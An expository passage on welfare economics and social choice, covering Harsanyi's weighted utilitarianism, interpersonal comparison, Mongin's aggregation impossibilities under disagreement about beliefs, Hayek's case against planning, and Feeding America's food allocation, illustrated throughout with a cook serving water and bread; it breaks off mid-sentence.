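The cook should serve water in hot weather and bread in cool weather. If the cook has to order the night before and both kinds of weather are equally likely, bread scores higher, 3.5 to 2.5. The group's ranking of water and bread changes with the weather, as Ana's does, but one formula with fixed weights gives all three answers.

The theorem does not determine the weights. If Ana's weight is a third of Ben's, the group prefers bread on hot days too, and it still satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026), in *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, point out that Harsanyi's argument does not establish where the weights come from. Making them equal doesn't solve the problem, because the meaning of equal weights changes whenever someone rescales Ana's numbers.

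### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi thought people could compare welfare by imagining themselves in one another's place. An extended preference ranks situations that include who one is and what one is like, such as "being Ana, thirsty, with bread" and "being Ben, hungry, with water". If the cook can also rank lotteries over such situations, the situations can all be scored on one scale. Suppose the cook scores being Ana with water at 100 and being Ana with bread at 0. Being Ben with bread scores 80 if it seems as good to the cook as an 80% chance of being Ana with water and a 20% chance of being Ana with bread. Being Ben with water scores 40 if it seems as good as a 40% chance of being Ana with water and a 60% chance of being Ana with bread. Serving water instead of bread then gives Ana 100 more points and Ben 40 fewer, so the cook should serve water.

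Greaves and Lederman argue that Ana can prefer being Ben, even though she could never be him. They support this with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who noticed that somebody in a supermarket was spilling sugar and only later realised that he was doing it. He already knew that there was a mess, and then he learned which shopper he was. People can have preferences as well as beliefs about which person they are. They can also prefer things they know will never happen, as a patient can prefer to be well while knowing that there is no cure.

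One person's extended preferences would not be enough to compare welfare if other people's were different, but Harsanyi argued that well-informed people would agree. He reasoned that preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and that the laws of psychology are the same for everyone. In his view, if two people still disagree about which of two lives would be better, the descriptions of those lives have left out some of these causes, and adding them should end the disagreement.

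Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what shapes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose a person's taste for comfort over excitement grows with age:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Here c is comfort, e is excitement and t is age. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, the person's utility is 3.85 at age 40 and 3.93 at age 60. The function describes only how age affects the person's preferences between comfort and excitement, so the increase doesn't mean that the person would like to be older. Multiplying the function by 100/t doesn't change the person's choices at any age, but utility then falls from 9.63 at age 40 to 6.55 at age 60.

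Similarly, thirst causes Ana to prefer water to bread, and it is also something she would rather avoid. Her choices while she is thirsty show how thirst affects her preferences, but not how bad it is to be thirsty.

Even if the description of a life includes the causes of a preference, the person judging that life is still influenced by the causes of their own preferences. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's tastes, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. Broome knows that an adviser wouldn't value this, and expects an adviser to have the opposite extended preference. Neither need be misinformed or irrational. Broome has no doubt that we can compare people's welfare, but thinks the comparison must rest on something other than preferences.

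This objection is weaker for thirst and hunger than for careers. People who value knowledge and people who value money could probably agree that it is worse to be Ana after a day without water than Ben after a late lunch. They might still misjudge how much worse it is. Gym-goers who had just exercised and those who hadn't gave quite different answers about the lost hikers, so the cook's score for being Ana may depend on how thirsty the cook is.

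Greaves and Lederman argue that extended preferences fail even if there is a good way to combine different people's. They use two people from another paper by Broome: Olga, who values intellectual achievement, and Neil, who values high earnings. Olga may think so little of Neil's values that she would rather be Neil as an academic than Neil as a banker. If extended preferences can overrule people's preferences about their own lives in this way, the theory no longer equates welfare with getting what one prefers, which was its starting point.

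Respecting both people's preferences for themselves and their preferences about whose position they would rather be in can lead to a circle. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer plan W to plan Z for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including both of them, would rather be Olga under Z than Neil under W, and would rather be Neil under Z than Olga under W. Then Olga under W is better off than Olga under Z, who is better off than Neil under W, who is better off than Neil under Z, who is better off than Olga under W. No ranking of the four positions can fit all of these preferences.

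A defender could require rational people to accept every fact about who is better off. If they may still disagree where there is no such fact, a single dissenter makes two lives incomparable. If even one rational person thought education was bad for people, no one could say that a life with more of it was better. If instead rational people must agree about everything, the theory becomes circular. One life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and they count as rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, while defining rational people as those who believe the truths of mathematics.

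They also argue that combining different extended preferences into one ranking brings back Arrow's problem. Like Pearce, they recommend giving up the independence condition.

### Three ways to set the weights

The cook could simply ask Ana and Ben how much they want each option. Rusonik and colleagues expect this to start an arms race, in which each person multiplies their own numbers to get more. Other methods avoid it by fixing something that counts the same for everyone:

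| Method | What counts equally |
|---|---|
| Common range | The distance between each person's worst and best outcomes |
| Urgency of need | Relief of needs that are equally severe |
| Just-noticeable differences | Each step that a person can barely feel |

In 1999 the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proposed the scale from 0 to 1 that Pettigrew rejected for one person's successive selves. If water and bread are the only possible outcomes, water is worth 1 to Ana on this scale and bread is worth 1 to Ben, so the totals are equal. But if the scale also includes a lift home, which Ana would value ten times as much as water, then water is worth only 0.1 to her and bread has a much higher total, even though nobody has offered her a lift.

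Rusonik and colleagues make the same objection using a believer who can imagine Heaven and Hell and an atheist who can't. Everyday goods take up a tiny part of the believer's range, so the atheist gets nearly all of them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks a common range is the right scale if utility only measures how far people get what they prefer. But he thinks this kind of utility isn't what matters morally.

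If the cook scales Ana's utilities separately in each state, the option she most wants is always worth 1, whether she is parched or barely thirsty. Using one range for all her states avoids this. In the packing example, if getting nothing is worth 0, water on a hot day would be worth 1 and bread on a cool day 0.5.

Rusonik and colleagues consider three people whose utilities for a quantity x of some good are √x, x and x². A planner who has 1 unit and wants the largest total utility gives a quarter of it to the √x person and the rest to the x person. With 1.2 units, the planner gives about 1.15 to the x² person, about 0.05 to the √x person and nothing to the x person. Rusonik and colleagues conclude that a planner should not mechanically add up people's own utilities, and they base their own model on need instead. The example is less worrying for water and bread, since few people gain more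 from each glass or slice than from the one before.

In their model, a planner counts how many people are in each "position", such as "very thirsty, with water". They assume that:

- the planner has a complete and transitive ranking of populations
- adding the same group of people to two populations doesn't change which is better
- any population is at least as good as nobody at all
- among comparable positions, a small advantage repeated often enough outweighs any larger disadvantage.

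Two positions are comparable if enough people in either would be at least as good as one person in the other. Rusonik and colleagues prove that the planner must then group comparable positions into classes, add up values within the most important class, and use the next class only to break a tie. Suppose relieving severe thirst is worth 5, relieving mild hunger is worth 1, and concert tickets belong to a lower class. Water for one very thirsty person then outranks bread for four slightly hungry people, but bread for six outranks the water, and no number of concert tickets outranks the water or the bread.

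The planner chooses the 5 and the 1, and may consider what people want but doesn't have to follow it. Rusonik and colleagues hope to limit this power by counting only what a society agrees are needs. They suggest asking, for instance, whether enough children losing their education could ever be worse than one child going hungry. People may agree more on such questions than on how much people enjoy things. But the planner still has to compare Ana and Ben by judgment, and Robbins would have called that judgment a convention.

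One version of the model gives each person a separate position for each need. In this version, the value of bread to Ana does not depend on how thirsty she is, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's drive model it does. Rusonik and colleagues say that a planner could drop this assumption. They also allow one position to describe all of a person's needs together, so that the value of bread can depend on thirst.

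Under strict priority for basic needs, a government could never pay for an opera house while anyone was hungry. Rusonik and colleagues reply that nobody can measure needs perfectly, so the government could spend an amount on opera that would make no noticeable difference to hunger. But many unnoticeable amounts can add up to a noticeable one, as the grains of sugar do in the thousand cups of coffee.

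The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using noticeable differences as the unit of welfare, so that each barely perceptible increase in pleasure counts the same whoever feels it. If Ana could distinguish twelve steps between her present thirst and complete relief, and Ben eight steps between his hunger and being full, the method would favor water over food by 12 to 8. This method gives us something to measure and doesn't depend on imaginary lifts home. But people who notice finer differences don't necessarily care more about them, so Ben might feel fewer steps but suffer more at each one.

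### How much of the problem comes from changing states

Suppose a million people each pass through ten states, and an observer sees only what they choose within each state. Each person's utilities then have a separate scale in each state, which makes ten million scales in all. The observer needs 9,999,999 exchange rates to put them in the same units. People can supply most of these rates by choosing in advance, at known odds, what to have in each state. Their choices join each person's ten scales into one and leave 999,999 exchange rates between people, as many as the observer would need if nobody's state ever changed.

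In practice, changing states cause more trouble than this count suggests. Projection bias can distort the choices people make in advance. To evaluate a policy that changes people's states, for example by preventing thirst instead of relieving it, an observer must also know how good or bad each state is in itself. But these problems concern comparisons within one life, where the person has experienced both sides. The observer would still need exchange rates between people even if every state were known and every forecast were correct. Step 4 of the argument from thirst and hunger is right that a sum needs a common scale, but most of the difficulty in finding one comes from comparing different people rather than from changes in their states.

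Many decisions don't require an exact rate. In the cook's original problem, bread is the better choice unless Ana's numbers should be multiplied by more than two. If the cook thinks the reasonable multipliers run from 0.5 to 1.5, bread is better under all of them. If they run from 1 to 3, the cook can't rank the two options without learning more, such as how long Ana has gone without water. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models incomplete comparisons of this general kind, both between people and between one person's states at different times.

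## When people also disagree about what will happen

Harsanyi's weighted sum assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. If people who want different food also disagree about tomorrow's weather, the group can face a conflict that no choice of weights will resolve. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an early result of this kind in 1979, and Philippe Mongin proved one within Savage's theory in 1995.

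Mongin (2015) explains the 1995 result informally in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. Suppose everyone in a group satisfies Savage's postulates, and members differ enough in both their probabilities and utilities. Suppose also that the group's own ranking must satisfy the postulates and the Pareto principle. If the principle applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option, the group has to adopt some member's probabilities or utilities unchanged. If it also applies when some people are indifferent, no group ranking meets all the conditions.

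### Two bets on the weather

For example, suppose that tomorrow Ana will be thirsty and Ben hungry, whatever the weather. Ana gets a utility of 1 from water and 0 from bread or nothing, while Ben gets 1 from bread and 0 from water or nothing. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of a hot day, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. The cook has to serve them both the same thing.

The cook could promise water if the day is cool, or could instead promise water if the day is hot and a one-in-four draw comes up. Ana values both promises at 0.2, and Ben doesn't care about either, so the group must be indifferent between them. If the group values water at all and gives heat a probability of p, then 1 − p = p/4, so p is 0.8.

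Now suppose the cook can make one of two promises: bread if the day is hot, or bread if the day is cool and the draw comes up. Ben values both promises at 0.2 and Ana doesn't care which is made, so the group must again be indifferent. This time p = (1 − p)/4, so p is 0.2.

The group can't hold both beliefs. It could treat water as worthless and adopt Ben's 20%, but then it would see no reason to serve water instead of nothing, even though serving water would help Ana and leave Ben no worse off. Treating bread as worthless would wrong Ben in the same way.

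If Ana and Ben agreed about the weather, the two pairs of promises would give the same p. If they disagreed about the weather but both wanted only water, the group could average their beliefs and use 50%. With three or more people, the theorem requires stronger differences, for example that nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'.

### Letting the group's ranking change with the weather

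The impossibility disappears if the group's utility may depend freely on the state, as Mongin (1998), in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, showed. The cook multiplies each person's utility by that person's own probability and adds the results:

| | If hot | If cool |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bread | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A plan's score is its entry for hot weather plus its entry for cool weather. Always serving water scores 1.0, and so does always serving bread. Serving water if it is hot and bread if it is cool scores 1.6. The score is Ana's expected utility plus Ben's, so any plan that both prefer scores higher.

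The group now ranks water above bread on a hot day and bread above water on a cool one, although what Ana and Ben each want doesn't depend on the weather. The ranking changes because Ana and Ben disagree about how likely each kind of weather is.

The table doesn't determine what the group believes. The scores fit both a group that puts the chance of heat at 80% and always values water at 1, and one that puts it at 20% and always values bread at 1. The same identification problem arises for a single person, but Ana at least has some opinion about the weather to find out. The group's table only adds up the expectations of Ana and Ben, who disagree about the weather. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, accept that such a group may have no probabilistic beliefs. Mongin thought this gave up too much for people who hold the view, often called Bayesianism,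 that rational choice combines utilities with definite probabilities, because that view "vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

On a hot day, the sum also has the odd effect of counting Ana's wants four times as much as Ben's, only because she thought heat more likely. Even if Ben were so hungry that bread was worth 3 to him, the cook would serve water, because Ana's water would count for 0.8 and Ben's bread for 0.6. Mongin and Pivato suggest that good predictors may deserve a reward for making better provision, and that poor predictors may need compensation. They add that skill or luck in forecasting perhaps shouldn't affect questions of social ethics. Misjudging the weather doesn't make Ben any less hungry. Still, both would have accepted the arrangement the night before, since each expected 0.8 from it and only 0.5 from a coin toss between water and bread.

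### Making the beliefs definite again

Mongin then used Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's method of hypothetical preferences to give everyone definite beliefs. Suppose Ana, Ben and the group all rank plans as if hot and cool weather were equally likely, and the group respects unanimity in these hypothetical rankings too. Ana would then be indifferent between water on a hot day and water on a cool one, and so would Ben, who doesn't want water. The group must therefore value water equally in both kinds of weather. By the same reasoning, it must value bread equally in both.

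We can combine these utilities with the group's actual ranking to find its actual beliefs. The group's scores for water, 0.8 and 0.2, imply an 80% chance of heat, but its scores for bread imply a 20% chance, which is the same contradiction as before.

The restriction returns in a weaker form that applies to each state separately. When a group has two people, it must share one person's probability for a state unless their utilities in that state are the same or exactly opposite, apart from scale. Mongin imagines two holidaymakers. In good weather, one cares whether they climb or canoe, and the other cares whether they picnic or swim. In bad weather, neither minds which of the four they do, so the group has to adopt one person's probability only because of their preferences in good weather.

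With more people, there is more room for compromise. Mongin constructs a case with three people and three states in which the group respects unanimity even though it gives each state a probability of one third, which matches nobody's beliefs. This is possible because the three people's utilities in each state overlap enough. Mongin concludes that state-dependent utility neither fully restores the paradox nor resolves it.

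### Savage's postulates or the Pareto principle

The cook's table violates both of Savage's state-independence postulates. P3 fails because the group's ranking of water and bread changes with the weather. P4 fails because the group would rather bet on heat if the prize is water, and on cool weather if the prize is bread. Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, argue that either postulate alone conflicts with the strong Pareto principle, so dropping only one does not remove the conflict.

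Changing the weights doesn't help. If Ana's utility counted five times as much, water would beat bread by 4 to 0.2 on a hot day and by 1 to 0.8 on a cool one. But if the cook could also serve a small cup of water, worth a tenth as much to Ana as a glass, the cup would beat bread by 0.4 to 0.2 in the heat and lose to it by 0.1 to 0.8 in the cool. P4 would also fail, because Ben's bread would still be worth more to the group in cool weather than in hot.

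Chambers and Hayashi consider a group that respects unanimous indifference and whose utility may depend on the state. As Sprumont (2018) summarises their result, the group's utility for each plan is a weighted sum of its members' utilities for that plan, as in the cook's table. In Mongin and Pivato's framework, a group can respect every unanimous preference and rank outcomes the same way in every state only if all its members have the same beliefs.

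When people disagree about the future, their preferences are easier to combine if the group's ranking may change with the state. This complicates the argument from thirst and hunger, which treats changing wants as an obstacle to adding up welfare. The cook can add up Ana's and Ben's expected utilities without ever overruling them when they agree, but can't say how likely the group thinks a hot day is.

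### Agreeing for opposite reasons

According to Mongin, most theorists would rather give up the Pareto principle than let the group violate Savage's postulates. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, support this choice with the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal, so each prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%.

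If each thinks his chance of winning is 85%, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from the duel. Both therefore prefer to fight, and the Pareto principle requires the group to prefer it too. Yet if their utilities count equally, the total will be −4 whoever wins. Their beliefs can't both be right, because the two chances add up to 170%.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. In a harmless version, Ana and Ben both prefer "water if hot, bread if cool" to the reverse. Either plan will give exactly one of them what they want, and under the one they both prefer, each expects to be that person.

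Mongin extends the objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that a new bridge will make life more convenient for the poor and destroy a traditional way of life. One group supports it only for the convenience, and another only because they want the old ways to disappear. Mongin thinks this agreement has no moral force either. That seems too strong, because Ana and Ben also have opposite reasons when they swap her bread for his water, and both get what they want. The duel is different because at least one man's reason for fighting is a false belief.

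Mongin argues that people may be the final judges of their own values but that others should scrutinise their factual beliefs. The line between values and factual beliefs is not sharp. For example, people think a hole in the ozone layer is bad partly because of what they believe it will do.

Gilboa and colleagues respond by applying the Pareto principle only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone accepts, such as prizes on a coin toss. They prove that a group that follows expected utility theory satisfies this restricted principle exactly when its utility is a linear combination of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of its members' probabilities.

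A rule about agreed probabilities constrains the group's beliefs even where people disagree, and one step of the proof shows how this begins. Suppose everyone thinks some event has a 50% chance, and the group prefers outcome x to outcome y. Each person is then indifferent between a bet that gives x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and a bet that gives the reverse. The group must be indifferent too, and since it prefers x to y, it must also give the event a 50% chance.

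With equal weights, the cook would put the chance of heat at 50% and value water and bread equally. "Water if hot, bread if cool" would then be no better for the group than the reverse, even though Ana and Ben both prefer it by 0.8 to 0.2. The group has definite beliefs again but no longer follows every unanimous preference.

### Agreeing because each knows too little

People can also agree on probabilities for bad reasons. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people, here Ana and Ben, must bet together on a card drawn from a pack with one joker. The chance of a joker is about 2%. Ana privately learns that the card is not from a black suit, and Ben learns that it is not from a red one. Each now puts the chance of a joker at about 4%, so both would rather bet on an ordinary card, and the restricted Pareto principle requires the group to prefer that bet. But their combined information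 makes the joker certain, while averaging their probabilities still gives about 4%.

Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance. Ana and Ben could avoid the mistake by talking. In a similar example with balls drawn from an urn, Mongin shows that both people change their minds and reach the right conclusion when each hears what the other thinks. Such an exchange is harder to arrange for a large population.

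A defender of the restricted principle could apply it only to beliefs people held before receiving any private information. Mongin and Pivato reply that where to draw this line is partly a matter of convention, and that the beliefs relevant to public policy usually reflect some information already. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, add that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the principle could also work out what each person has learned. For example, Ana's beliefs rule out every black card. The planner could then combine the information directly.

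### Separating values from beliefs

Other theorists have changed the test for when unanimity counts. Mongin and Pivato describe a 2014 proposal by Gilboa and others, under which unanimity for an option counts only if some single set of probabilities would make that option at least as good as the alternative for everyone. The duel fails this test because the two men can't both have more than a 5/6 chance of winning.

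In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), Alon and Gayer let the group keep a set of probabilities, each a weighted average of its members' beliefs, and judge each option by whichever is least favourable to it. The cook might then consider any chance of heat from 20% to 80%. The group no longer needs one precise opinion, but Mongin and Pivato argue that the joker example is still a problem. Ana and Ben agree on a 4% chance of a joker, so every average of their beliefs is also 4%.

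Pivato and Tchouante use events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, even when they disagree about almost everything else. Suppose Ana expects tomorrow's temperature to be about 30°C and Ben expects about 18°C. Both would still put the chance that its fourth decimal digit is even at close to 50%, and closer still for later digits. Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto principle only to preferences that persist along such a sequence of events. It implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it does not constrain the group's beliefs. New information about the weather would change Ana's and Ben's temperature forecasts but hardly affect the probabilities they assign to the later digits, so this principle largely avoids complementary ignorance.

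Pivato and Tchouante handle beliefs with another principle, which applies only when the options have the same two possible outcomes and everyone agrees which is better. If everyone follows expected utility theory, this principle implies that the group's probabilities must be a weighted average of its members'. But the two bets on the card also have the same two outcomes, winning or not, so the principle gives the wrong answer about the joker too. Pivato and Tchouante regard the group's values as an ethical question and its beliefs as a question about evidence, so a planner can use their principle for utilities and estimate probabilities in some other way.

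Pivato and Tchouante's 2022 draft extends the result about utilities to people whose wants depend on the state, provided that a change of state only multiplies all of a person's utilities by the same positive number. This condition could fit someone who cares less about everything when ill. It excludes Ana's original reversal, because multiplying utilities by a positive number can't change which of two goods ranks higher.

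State-dependent preferences also make it harder to tell when unanimity is spurious. The duellists' willingness to fight would also fit two men who think their chances are even, and who value winning at 1.7 and losing at −1.5. Each would again expect 0.10 from the duel, but they would agree on the probabilities, and the total would be 0.2 whoever won. One reason Duffie and Sprumont refuse to weaken the Pareto principle, according to the draft, is that beliefs are hard to infer from such preferences. They accept instead that the group will not always follow expected utility theory.

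## Hayek's case against a single social goal, and ways to manage without one

The cook chooses among a few meals for two guests, but a government that ran a whole economy would have to decide how much water, bread, cloth and steel to produce and who should get them. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argued that there is no ranking that could guide such a government. He wrote that the welfare and happiness of millions "cannot be measured on a single scale of less and more", which is close to step 5 of the argument from thirst and hunger, although he did not base his claim on changing wants.

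### A place for every need

Hayek wrote that communists, fascists and other collectivists all aimed to organise the whole of society's resources for one goal, which they usually called "the common good" or "the general welfare". He objected that nobody can decide what to do from such phrases alone. All the members of a planning board can favour the general welfare and still disagree about whether to build a hospital or a power station. A people's welfare, like one person's happiness, depends on many things that can be combined in countless ways. To choose a single plan, the board needs a scale of values "in which every need of every person is given its place".

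The scale need only be complete enough to decide between the planners' options, but if they control everything, they have a great many options. A board with twenty possible projects, each of which it can build or not, has 1,048,576 plans to compare. It can't score the projects one at a time, because a power station is worth more if there is also a mine to supply it. For the same reason, Hayek thought a parliament could not produce a sensible plan by voting on it clause by clause.

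A single scale ranking all of a society's goals would amount to a complete moral code, and Hayek thought nobody had one. Shared morals forbid theft, but they don't determine how many violinists a society should train for every hundred nurses. People in a free society have had no reason to agree about this, because each person decides how to spend their own time and money.

No one mind could survey all the needs that compete for a society's resources. Hayek stressed that this is true even if people aren't selfish, because the most generous person can know about only a tiny fraction of other people's needs. He added that scales of value exist only in individual minds, so every scale is partial, and the scales differ and often conflict. He concluded that people should be free, within limits, to act on their own values.

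The claim about individual minds is the weakest part of Hayek's argument. A ranking has to belong to someone, but it can cover outcomes for a whole group, as Harsanyi's weighted sum of individual utilities does. A short formula can also rank more plans than anyone could list. A parliament could adopt such a formula, but it would still have to agree on the weights and find out the utilities, so Hayek's points about disagreement and ignorance hold even without the claim about individual minds.

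Hayek also argued that every member of a democratic parliament might prefer some plan to no plan, yet no particular plan might have a majority over no plan. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo can share the cost of a van to bring them water, bread or blankets. Each wants a different load, and would rather keep the money than pay for either of the others. All three favour hiring a van, but every load loses to "no van" by two votes to one. Hayek compared such people to a group who commit themselves to a journey without agreeing where to go. He expected frustrated parliaments to hand the decision to experts, who would have to impose their own ranking. Unlike a general, who can work under delegated powers because winning the campaign is his only goal, an economic planner has to choose between goals.

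### Values, knowledge and changing states

This argument rests on the facts that people value different things and know little about each other's needs. Both would be true even if nobody's wants ever changed.

Suppose everyone in a town agrees that water should go to whoever is thirstiest and bread to whoever is hungriest. People's states change by the hour, but the town still has a common objective because the rule stays the same. Changing states make it harder to keep track of who needs what, but they don't create disagreement about what matters.

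Suppose a planner knows exactly what state everyone is in and what they want. Ana thinks the town should spend its spare money on a clinic, and Ben thinks it should go to a concert hall. They would disagree just as much if states such as thirst never affected them, and the planner couldn't work out which to build by learning more about them.

Hayek developed the point about knowledge in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) quotes his phrase for what planners lack, "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples included knowing that a ship or lorry is about to make a journey half empty. Knowing who is thirsty this afternoon is the same kind of knowledge, so changing states fit his argument as one of several reasons why information goes out of date.

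The Mises Institute's *Hayek's Political Argument against Socialism* notes that Hayek's argument about values would work even if objective values existed, as long as most people couldn't readily grasp them, or the ones they could grasp didn't settle the disputes that planners face.

### Planners who use prices, and planners who plan less

By 1944 two socialist economists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, had proposed a way to plan without ranking everyone's needs. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that a socialist economy could not use machines and factories efficiently, because without private owners they would have no real market prices. Lange and Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself.

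Lange thought the board could find the right prices by trial and error. Suppose it has 300,000 bottles of water to sell each day at $1, and shoppers ask for 340,000. The board raises the price until they ask for 300,000. As in Walras's theory of exchange, nobody has to compare one shopper's thirst with another's.

Hayek's 1945 essay was mainly a response to this proposal. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain, he thought that much of what people know about their own work is tacit or goes out of date before it can reach a board, and that an analysis that gives the planner this knowledge "assumes the problem away". A board can easily see that the water has run out, but it is less likely to know that a cheap repair would make one of the wells yield more. The board would also still have to decide questions of value that prices don't settle, such as how much money each person should have and how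 much the society should invest for later generations.

Another reply was that real planners attempt much less than Hayek described. The British economist Evan Durbin wrote in 1945 that planning, as most people used the word, meant "a principle of administration and not an inflexible budget of production". Makovi (2016), in *The Freedom of the Prices*, objects that this overlooks Hayek's main concern, whether individuals or officials do the planning. His objection gives a reason to worry about liberty under Durbin's public boards, but it doesn't show that the boards would need a complete ranking of everyone's needs.

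The philosopher Jeremy Shearmur, whose 1996 book the Mises Institute discusses, asks why public pensions, health insurance or safety rules should need more than majority support. A parliament can decide that clean water matters more than a new stadium without deciding how either compares with everything else. Its ranking is partial, like the one Bernheim and Rangel's method gives for Ana, but it is enough to choose between the two.

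Hayek accepted much of this. He thought that practically all citizens would agree on some functions of the state and a large majority on others, but that agreement would shrink as the state took on more. But he also warned that a state can't keep expanding without affecting the rest of life. By 1928 the German authorities directly controlled more than half of the national income, which he thought gave them indirect control of almost all economic life. Later experience suggests that this is too simple. French public spending has been more than half the size of the economy for decades, yet French people still choose their own jobs and groceries, partly because much of the spending goes to pensions and benefits that recipients use as they like.

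Scholars disagree about whether Hayek meant the book to apply to welfare states. Makovi reports that Andrew Farrant and Edward McPhail think he did and count the survival of free welfare states as evidence against him. Makovi thinks that the book's target was command socialism, though some of its arguments also apply to detailed regulation.

### Agreeing on means

Hayek conceded that people are most likely to agree on common action when its aim is "a means capable of serving a great variety of purposes". This point is more useful for state-dependent wants than any of the replies above. Ana may want a water main to drink from after her walks, Ben to brew beer, and Cleo to grow roses. They can all vote for it without ranking those uses.

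John Rawls based his theory of justice on a similar idea. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he listed primary goods, which a rational person would want whatever else they wanted: basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Rawls used them to compare how well institutions treat people without measuring anyone's satisfaction. Like Ana's two dollars for the buffet car, these goods stay useful when a person's wants change. But Rawls went much further than Hayek's remark about voluntary agreement. He wanted society to arrange inequalities in these goods to benefit the people who had least, and people who agree that the goods are useful can still disagree about how to distribute them.

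In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. Someone who can't walk needs more money than others to get around. Suppose Ana works outdoors in the heat and needs five litres of water a day, while Ben works in an office and needs two. If each gets three litres, Ana is dehydrated and Ben has a litre to spare.

Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of their community. Capabilities differ both from goods and from what people end up doing. In one of Sen's examples, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. The aim that everyone should be able to avoid thirst stays the same, while the water it requires varies from person to person and from day to day.

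This approach needs more information. An official can count dollars, but has to learn something about Ana's body and job to know how much water she needs. Sen's approach also needs weights to compare a policy that improves nutrition with one that improves mobility, and choosing those weights requires part of the ranking that Hayek thought nobody had. Sen accepted partial rankings here. If one policy gives everybody at least as much of every capability as another, and gives somebody more of at least one, we can tell it is better without choosing weights.

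### A million people and 300,000 bottles

Large numbers sound like an obstacle to planning, but they make some things easier. Suppose each of a million people has a 30% chance of being thirsty this afternoon, and that one person's thirst tells us nothing about another's. The expected number of thirsty people is 300,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number typically falls from this, is

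√(1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 458.

On about 95% of afternoons the number will be within 900 of 300,000, an error of 0.3% at most. For a group of ten people, the expected number is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so a forecast is often wrong by half. The total for a million is so steady because people's states differ, with some becoming thirsty as others drink. Step 2 of the argument from thirst and hunger treats these same differences as a difficulty.

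This fails if something makes many people thirsty at once. Suppose a heat wave strikes on one day in ten and raises everyone's chance of thirst to 60%. If the chance on other days is 26.7%, each person is still thirsty on 30% of days overall.

| | Average number thirsty | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 267,000 | 440 |
| Heat-wave days | 600,000 | 490 |
| All days together | 300,000 | 100,000 |

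The uncertainty is now over two hundred times as large, and adding more people would not reduce it as a share of the total. A planner who knows the weather forecast can recover most of the lost accuracy, but an unforeseen shock leaves the planner with half the water people need.

Even with a perfect forecast of the total, the town can't tell who is thirsty. If it hands out 300,000 bottles at random on an afternoon when 300,000 people are thirsty, only about 90,000 will reach thirsty people, and 210,000 thirsty people will get nothing. The town would do much better to leave the bottles where people can help themselves. If only thirsty people take one, a stock of 301,400 will be enough on about 999 afternoons in 1,000. This assumes a single stock that everyone can reach. If the town splits into 1,000 neighbourhoods of 1,000 people, each with its own stock, each neighbourhood needs about 44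 spare bottles to run out as rarely, or 44,000 in all instead of 1,400.

Offering free bottles isn't enough when there are fewer bottles than thirsty people, as in a heat wave. The town could sell them instead, but what people will pay depends on their money as well as their thirst. Suppose a person's utility from money is the natural logarithm of the amount they have, and a bottle would add 0.2 to Ana's utility and 0.02 to Ben's, on a scale that lets us compare them. If Ana has $20 and Ben has $500, Ana will pay at most $3.63 and Ben $9.90. Ben gets the bottle, although it would do Ana ten times as much good. If they had $100 each, Ana would pay up to $18.13 and Ben only $1.98. We can tell who wants something more from what they will pay only when they have similar amounts to spend.

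### How American food banks bid for food

Feeding America, the largest hunger-relief organisation in the United States, faced this problem with food. It receives truckloads of surplus food from companies and passes them on to more than 200 regional food banks, most of which supply local pantries. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how Feeding America changed its method of allocating food in 2005. Canice Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, helped design the new method.

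Before then, food banks waited in a queue, and each one's place depended on how much food it had received compared with its "Goal Factor", which was roughly the number of poor people in its area. When a load became available, the food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse it, and refusing counted against its place as much as accepting did. By weight, this method distributed food almost exactly in proportion to the Goal Factor, since a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received 1.01% more food.

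But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what the food banks gave out, and it didn't know what they had received from local donors. It once offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them. Other food banks lacked the refrigerators to store a load of milk. Like the town that hands out bottles at random, Feeding America got the totals right but often sent food banks things they didn't need or couldn't store.

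Charging money would have shown which food banks wanted a load most. Feeding America rejected this because a food bank's budget would then have depended on its fund-raising and on how rich its area was. Prendergast and the other designers, most of whom ran food banks themselves, created an artificial currency called shares instead. It works like this:

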